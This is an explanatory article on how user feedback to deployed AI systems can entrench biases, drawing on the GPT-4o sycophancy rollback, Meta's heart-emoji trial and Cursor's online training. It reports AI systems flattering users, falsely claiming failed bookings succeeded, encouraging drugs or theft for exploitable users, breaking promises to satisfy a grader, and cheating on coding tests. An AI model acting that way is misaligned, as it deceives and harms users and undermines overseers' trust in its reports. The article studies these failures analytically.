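# Whether user feedback on deployed AI systems entrenches biases against the organisation's objectives

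## How a deployed system learns from its users

Deployment feedback is any signal from the users of a running AI system that its operator uses to change the system. For example, a customer might click thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a programmer might delete half of a suggested function, or a claims handler might overrule a recommended payout. Operators collect these signals because no test before launch covers everything users will ask, and because hiring people to label examples is slow and expensive.

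Users and operators do not always want the same thing. A bank wants its assistant to state fees correctly, but a customer may prefer to hear that there is nothing to worry about. If the assistant learns from customer feedback, its answers can move away from what the bank wants without anyone at the bank deciding they should. People who build and study these systems disagree about how often this happens and whether ordinary precautions prevent it.

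### What users' signals reveal

The most visible kind of feedback is the explicit rating: a thumbs up or down, a star score, or a choice between two answers. A rating records that one person liked or disliked an answer, but not why. It also doesn't show whether the answer was true, unless the person already knew. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, a method for training on complaints, cite a vendor's guide that puts the share of users who leave ratings at 1 to 3%, and they add that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

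Edits carry more information, because the user writes down something closer to what they wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studied large language models (LLMs) that draft text for people to correct. A trainer can teach the model to imitate the corrected text, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of rewriting users do. None of these methods is safe by itself. A user may fix only the worst sentence and send the rest, so imitation would teach the model a mediocre answer. If the aim is to reduce rewriting, an untouched draft gets the best possible score, whether the user thought it excellent or never read it.

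In an override, a member of staff replaces the system's output with their own decision. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the system had scored too low to qualify. The override shows that someone with authority disagreed with the system in one case. It may take years to find out who was right, and sometimes nobody ever does. If the officer had rejected the applicant, nobody would have learnt whether that person would have repaid.

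Other signals are implicit, meaning the operator infers them from what people do next. GitHub at first tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, to maximise the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on this share could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes similar measures at Cursor, which makes a code editor (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by scores). Cursor tracks whether an edit survives in the programmer's code and whether the next message is a complaint.

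*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the many complaints in chat logs by what the user does: rephrase the request, object that the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it, or ask for something missing. In the later turns of long conversations, feedback made up more than half of users' messages. Users express satisfaction less often than dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues used roughly 89,000 conversations, of which a language model labelled about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Praise also doesn't always indicate good work. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests, and that some did so to coax it into harmful tasks.

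Operators can use complaints to correct a model's answers, but many complaints seem to apply only to the user who made them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave a large model answers that real users had complained about. The model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it did not. Another model judged the fixes, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on these conversations. Complaints also helped in a separate test with deliberately planted errors, where agreement was strong. However, when the researchers had a model select the complaints that should apply to everyone asking the same question, it selected only 47.9%. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating a preference that others asking for a pasta recipe may not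 share.

None of the signals described so far can contain information that the user lacked. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this limit with small language models retrained each night on the day's apparent successes. In one experiment, simulated customers could read the conversation but could not see the database where the agent did its work. Although a separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, 80% of the "successes" used for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The models were tiny and the customers artificial, so the figure does not predict the rate in a commercial service. But a real bank customer who is told the wrong fee also cannot see the error until the statement arrives.

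### How a signal changes the system

An operator can use feedback to retrain the model, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The operator can also leave the weights unchanged and add text for the model to read before answering, such as a stored rule or a past correction. Or the operator can use feedback to choose which of several versions to release.

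The pace of retraining varies widely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Jackson and colleagues report new versions of Cursor's coding agent as often as every five hours. Cursor said that rolling out a version of its autocomplete tool and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

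To undo what a model has learnt from its users, operators usually go back to a saved version, which loses the good lessons with the bad. They rarely try to remove one lesson alone, because it is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. OpenAI went back to an earlier version in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users when it should have corrected them. The full rollback took around 24 hours. Some designs, including Kongsilp's, keep new learning in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise never changes. Detaching the adapter restores the original model but also loses everything learnt since.

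Stored text can change the assistant's answers almost immediately. If the bank recorded in the morning that cash withdrawals abroad carry a separate charge, the assistant could include this in its answers by lunchtime. Deleting the entry is just as quick, provided someone remembers it is there. OpenAI made a similar change in the April episode when it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, late on the Sunday night before it began the full rollback.

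It is hard to decide where a stored correction should apply, and retraining has the same difficulty. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, note that a single message may mix a correction, a preference and a new request. In their example, a user corrects a fact, asks for an analogy from the kitchen and requests an unrelated poem. The corrected fact should carry over to every future answer, but the kitchen analogy should not.

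Choosing between versions is the least obvious way a system learns from its users, because it can happen without any user's rating entering the training data. In an A/B test, the operator gives a new version to some users, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one Copilot feature and tests them offline, with its own staff and in A/B experiments. An operator that repeatedly keeps whichever candidate users like best will shift the product towards their tastes. The speed of this shift depends on how long each test takes to gather enough users, and the operator can reverse it by restoring an older version. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some products use people's choices to train future models, while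 others use them only for evaluation. OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both purposes in the GPT-4o update.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Retraining on preferences usually starts with a person comparing two answers to the same question and picking one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often merely better than the other, and both may be wrong.

The trainer uses many such picks to build a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single score for each answer. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In the standard version, only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero predicts an even split between the answers, and a gap of one predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The calculation doesn't include whether either answer is true, so if both misstate a fee and the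 customer picks the friendlier one, the reward model learns to give friendlier answers higher scores.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so trainers either use methods that accept single ratings or supply a second answer to make a pair. Wang and colleagues pair an answer that a user complained about with a new answer from the model, which they treat as the better of the two.

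Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for not simply chasing the highest score: the model may exploit the reward model's errors, finding answers that score well and are bad. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, training looks for the model π that maximises

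E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, E is the average over the new model's answers, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the reference model π_base. A large β means a weak penalty, so training favours high scores more strongly. (Many textbooks multiply the penalty by β instead, which reverses the meaning.) The penalty limits new faults, but it also keeps the model close to the reference model's existing faults.

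### Bias, drift and entrenchment at an invented bank

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant, and its written policy requires accurate and complete information about fees. That requirement is the organisation's objective, meaning what the body responsible for the system has stated the system should do, in a policy, specification or target. The bank cannot check every answer against the policy, so managers track the share of answers that customers rate thumbs-up. This share is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a similar arrangement, in which a document of principles called the Model Spec sets out the intended behaviour and thumbs ratings help teach the model to apply those principles.

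Here, a bias is a systematic difference between what the system does and what the objective calls for. Some biases exist before any customer gives feedback. The bank's assistant leaves out the charge for cash withdrawals abroad because it learnt from old call transcripts in which staff seldom mentioned it. Feedback can also create new biases. After launch, customers who ask about card payments abroad give better ratings to "most people pay very little" than to "you will pay 3%", and when the bank retrains the assistant on those ratings, it becomes vaguer about the 3% charge.

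Drift is a change in a system's behaviour over successive updates that nobody chose. For example, a bank's AI system might state the fee in 95 of 100 answers about card payments in January, 91 in March and 80 in June, without anyone at the bank having chosen this. The same decline would reflect a policy rather than drift if managers had decided in March that short answers should omit percentages.

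A bias is entrenched when later data, rules or users have come to depend on it, which makes it harder to remove. By June the bank has collected its best-rated answers as examples for the next round of training, call-centre staff have copied the soothing phrases into their own guidance, and regular customers expect them. A version that states the 3% now earns worse ratings than it would have in January. Part of the cause is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it next learns from. Kongsilp's nightly retraining was such a loop. Each night's model learnt from attempts that earlier nights' training had influenced, so small errors of judgement could compound.

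Drift and entrenchment can occur separately. If the bank notices the vague answers in February and restores the January version, there has been drift but little entrenchment. The omission of the cash charge becomes entrenched without drift, because the assistant's behaviour on that point never changes, but customers who have never heard of the charge keep rewarding the incomplete answer, and each reward adds to the examples in its favour.

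Organisations seldom have a single objective. The bank also wants satisfied customers, short calls and few formal complaints, and these goals conflict. OpenAI says that in training it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. An answer can fall short on one of these criteria because it does well on another. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to defined goals or references, so what looks biased in one setting may be intended in another. Anyone who reports a bias therefore has to name the objective they measured it against.

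A departure from the objective can also be good for users. If the bank's policy were to steer people towards an expensive account, customers who gave the sales talk low ratings would move the assistant away from the bank's objective and towards their own interests. Or the fee table in the policy might be out of date, and the customers who complained might be right.

### Where opinions divide

One view is that user feedback pulls systems away from the organisation's objectives, because people reward what pleases them, training reinforces that behaviour, and the organisation finds out late. A second view is that feedback keeps systems in line with those objectives, because users run into errors that no test anticipated and have every reason to object to them. A third view is that feedback can do either, depending on how the organisation governs it, including which signals it accepts, how widely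 it applies a correction and what tests a new version must pass before release.

Much of the disagreement is about things that someone could measure. Are users' ratings biased away from the organisation's objective, or just noisy? If the bias is small, does training amplify it? Does the system apply one customer's correction only to the cases it fits? Does changing the assistant also change its customers, and therefore the data for its next version? When staff overrule the system, are they following the organisation's goals or their own habits? Can testing each update before release prevent a gradual decline if each step is too small to fail the test?

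## The view that user feedback pulls systems off course

People who hold this view think that users' approval differs from the organisation's objective, and that a system trained on approval will eventually reach cases where the two conflict. They don't usually think that users are foolish or malicious. At the invented bank, a customer who clicks thumbs-up is reporting that the answer was reassuring, quick or politely worded. A good answer usually both pleases the customer and follows the bank's policy, so managers come to trust the ratings.

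Users also see only part of what a system did, which is why Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent for tasks it had failed. Users usually rate an answer soon after they receive it, but a bank customer may not discover for years that advice about a loan was bad, and by then the operator has already trained on the rating.

These errors would matter less if they were random, because they would tend to cancel out over many ratings. When errors lean in one direction, training pushes the assistant the same way, as it did with the bank's 3% charge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training any system to maximise a signal gives it an incentive to influence the source of that signal by whatever means work.

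They also explain why users may be easier to exploit than the annotators developers pay to judge answers. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A deployed assistant reads the user's messages, and sometimes a stored memory of earlier ones, so it can learn what works on a particular kind of person.

Operators also value this feedback because satisfied users come back. Critics see this as part of the danger, because a company that depends on returning users will be slow to distrust feedback that helps keep them.

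### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this kind in a large commercial product. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Adding the reward was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

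Adding one reward can weaken the effect of another, even when the other stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal counts for half as much as the primary signal, the honest answer scores half a point higher overall. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores one point higher.

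Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, including on the evaluations that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

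No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It decided to launch based on the numbers, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

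The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday this behaviour had led OpenAI to start withdrawing it.

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the flattery was a bias by the company's own written standard. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

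OpenAI published two explanations, which differ in emphasis. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. With these remedies, OpenAI would still rely mainly on users' approval but try to measure it better.

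OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, dealt more with how it decides to release a model. The company said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, check more carefully whether models followed the Model Spec, and give more weight to the impressions of staff who try a model by hand. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

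### How growth figures weighed in the decision

Neither of OpenAI's accounts discusses growth targets, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that these targets mattered. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

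The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH because they thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem but, in the reporters' words, "performance metrics won out over vibes". When OpenAI's teams later reviewed the update, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

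OpenAI already relied on users' preferences when it trained GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the number of daily ChatGPT users rose sharply. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

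This history makes the good A/B results less reassuring. A model trained to win comparisons between answers ought to do well when users compare its answers with another version's, so the results confirmed that the training had worked but were not independent evidence that the answers were good.

OpenAI restored the previous version, from late March, which staff called GG, but this did not remove the problem either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost the improvements in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG.

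Many users had also grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, which entrenched the bias further. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. According to the report that Low reprinted, Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

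OpenAI rejects the idea that it puts growth before users' welfare. Its spokeswoman told the Times that the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances it with expert review and extensive testing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI and some others say that nobody yet knows how far the chatbot caused such crises, or whether these people would have become ill anyway. Some of the cases also occurred outside the few days when HH was running.

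### How much of the flattery came from the ratings

The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of several changes in the April update, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from OpenAI's instruction rather than from user feedback.

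Models can also be sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the preceding stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

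Those models did not learn from live ratings by a product's users, so the finding doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. But it suggests that ratings may have strengthened an existing bias more than they created a new one. OpenAI's statement that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check also supports this, since the tendency must already have existed for the reward to restrain it.

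### An experiment with simulated ratings

Unlike a product launch, an experiment can isolate the effect of ratings. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues published a study in which they trained a model almost entirely on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

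They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them.
- In the booking setting, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings.
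- In the politics setting, users asked questions that gave away their opinions.

At first the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training it had learnt harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged people to drink, steal or take drugs, and sometimes explained how. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through. It stopped mentioning the drawbacks of risky choices, and it agreed strongly with political views, however extreme. Three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, showed the same pattern.

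In these first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people in trouble would rate an honest answer more highly. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users exploitable, meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learnt to recognise these users from notes about their character and encouraged their habits, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

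An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that 98 users in 100 rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two rate sound advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 7.90, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes gets 8.02. Training favours this last model, even though its gain of 0.12 over sound advice for everyone would hardly show on a manager's chart.

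The notes in the 2% run described the exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which might seem to make them too easy to identify. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary cue: exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learnt to use the colour. When the opening messages contained no cue, it had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

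### Two remedies that disappointed

Williams and colleagues tried two precautions that an operator might reasonably take. The first was to mix in examples from two public collections in which people had marked answers as better or worse for safety. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the trained models looked better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so an operator who relied on those tests might have thought the precaution had worked.

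Such tests were poor at finding this kind of fault. Even models trained only with exploitable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. A test made up of general questions may never include the cue that triggers the bad behaviour.

The second remedy was a filter. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the main model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions:

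- a general instruction to look for harm
- a longer set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed
- the general instruction again, but with the rejected conversations kept as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining them did not reliably add up their benefits.

The booking results were the most troubling. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learnt to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge model passed many of these conversations, even though it had access to the error message and its instructions stated that hiding errors from the user was deception. A customer who is falsely told that a ticket is booked will find out at the airport, but one who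 has decided to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool failed.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model kept learning harmful behaviour. It seems to have learnt from the borderline cases the judge missed, and to have developed more harmful behaviour than any of them contained.

### The objection that the users were not real

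Critics can fairly say that this experiment was set up to produce harmful behaviour. Language models simulated the users, the booking tool always broke down, and users who took up risky habits were glad they had. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because their conclusion holds as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Repeating the study on real people would have been expensive and, with conversations about addiction and violence, hard to justify ethically. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about whether an answer was correct.

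This reply is valid but limited. The researchers chose the 2% figure and did not observe it in any population. Their training also relied almost entirely on ratings, whereas a commercial developer combines ratings with other rewards.

Meta has since run a test that answers part of the objection, with real users and other rewards in place. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as paid annotators had judged them.

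Meta then tested the three versions on the public, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version that ignored them, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both weighted versions. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the team optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". It had probably learnt to say goodbye because users often send a heart as they finish a conversation.

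The reward model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such cases from its training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues do not share this pessimism. They recommend the method and consider the moderate weight a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness. Their results still support two of the pessimists' claims, that real users' approval differs from what the developer wants and that training exploits the difference. But the harm was far milder than in the simulations, with over-affectionate goodbyes rather than encouragement to steal. Meta could also limit the effect by lowering one weight.

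### Models that side with their grader

Critics also worry about what a model learns from being scored over a long period. It might learn particular habits that happen to score well, such as ending on a warm note. Or it might learn a more general habit of working out what the scoring process rewards and supplying it. The general habit would be harder to correct, because the model would behave as intended whenever the scoring process rewarded what the organisation wanted.

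*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its developer or its grader. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows its grader.

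The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. With a version from early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

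A second set of tests used morally neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, whether the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was only between users and leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little. The trend towards the grader was strong in some coding tasks and uncertain in others.

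The team also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learnt to cheat on coding tests because another organisation's training rewarded it. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with an average of 33 points for the original model.

These findings support the pessimists less directly than the Meta trial does. An automatic program scored the model's code, so customer approval played no part, and in some of the tests the model ignored users' wishes. The evidence that the tendency grows also comes from a single training run, measured mostly on short programming tasks. The bank could still face a similar problem. If customers' ratings supply the score, a model with this tendency would aim for customers' approval and follow the bank's fee policy only when doing so earned approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest that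 a model trained on human feedback may be most sensitive to what earns reward in ordinary conversation, but they did not test such a model in that setting.

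## The view that user feedback keeps systems on course

People who hold this view point out that a system is already biased when it launches. Its designers trained it on old records and on guesses about what users would ask, some of them wrong. These faults stay until somebody finds and corrects them. Users are well placed to find them, because they bring real problems to the system and lose time when it fails.

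Supporters of this view claim that people trying to get work done will, on balance, reward what works and object to what doesn't. This is most plausible where users can check the result, as programmers can by running the code. The most detailed evidence comes from coding tools, particularly Cursor.

### How a frozen system entrenches bias

Suppose the invented bank worries about flattery and decides that its assistant will never learn from customers. The assistant keeps leaving out the charge for cash withdrawals abroad whenever the subject comes up. Although the assistant never changes, its bias becomes harder to remove. Call-centre staff who rely on its answers stop mentioning the charge too, and two years later the bank trains a replacement on recent transcripts, which now include the old assistant's answers.

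A frozen system can also acquire new biases when the organisation's objective changes. If the bank cuts its card fee from 3% to 2%, an assistant that still quotes 3% will be wrong every time. A customer with the new price list would probably object the day the fee changes.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to imitate the answers in real chatbot conversations with training it on users' reactions to those answers. Imitation lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Training the same model on users' reactions instead raised its score from 81.9 to 83.2. Some of the fall probably happened because older, weaker models had written many of the answers. But users had also expressed dissatisfaction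 in more than half of the conversations, and training by imitation made no use of this.

An organisation could use a language model instead of users to judge answers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, warn that this also creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs increasingly reflect its own biases.

These arguments show that a deployed system needs correction, but not that users must supply it. The bank's auditors know its fee policy better than its customers do, so supporters also have to show that users notice things that auditors and tests miss.

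### Errors that tests miss

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly on simulated programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Real people give short, vague instructions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding tests with CursorBench, an internal test built from its engineers' work. The median task description in CursorBench has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests. Cursor found that scores on public tests often matched real usefulness only loosely.

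Tests that rely on a language model as judge have a further weakness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. One error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so it would have deleted every account. They then asked two models to improve the flawed answers, with and without feedback explaining the fix. The larger model removed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller model removed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped both a little.

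The researchers next took the cases where a model had fixed the error only with feedback, and asked a strong judge model to compare the revisions made with and without it. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when the smaller model had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when the larger one had. Models also seem to be less accurate at judging errors that they can't fix unaided. As judge, the larger model was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

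This is good evidence that a model can have the same blind spots when writing and when judging, and that outside information can expose them. It is weaker evidence about users, because the feedback on the planted errors came from the model that had planted them, which had the right answers that real users often lack.

### What Cursor Tab learns from acceptance and rejection

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor wanted Tab to show fewer wrong suggestions, because they distracted programmers.

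One remedy would have been a separate filter to hide weak suggestions. Cursor chose to retrain the model so that it would produce fewer of them. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

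The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will make no suggestion below that threshold. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The model learns from programmers' behaviour how likely they are to accept a suggestion, but Cursor decides how likely acceptance must be to justify interrupting them. If Cursor had counted only acceptances, training would never have favoured withholding a suggestion.

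The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions and programmers would accept about 303. Programmers would get about the same amount of help but reject about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

Feedback made Tab more restrained, as Cursor intended, which is a counterexample to the claim that learning from approval always makes a product more eager to please. But Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code worked or whether programmers kept it.

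### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor retrains it on users' responses, in a cycle of about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version, across billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).
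2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the updated model through its own tests, including CursorBench, to check for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The speed matters because the calculation behind each update is exact only if the rewarded actions came from the model now being trained. If last week's Composer often deleted comments and this week's doesn't, last week's records will contain many complaints about deleted comments and none about this week's new faults. Jackson and colleagues add that older data raises the risk of pushing a habit past the point where it helps. They say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that progress takes large batches.

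Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The first two improvements are small, but a company that can release several versions a day could accumulate many of them.

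### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues also disclose two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want.

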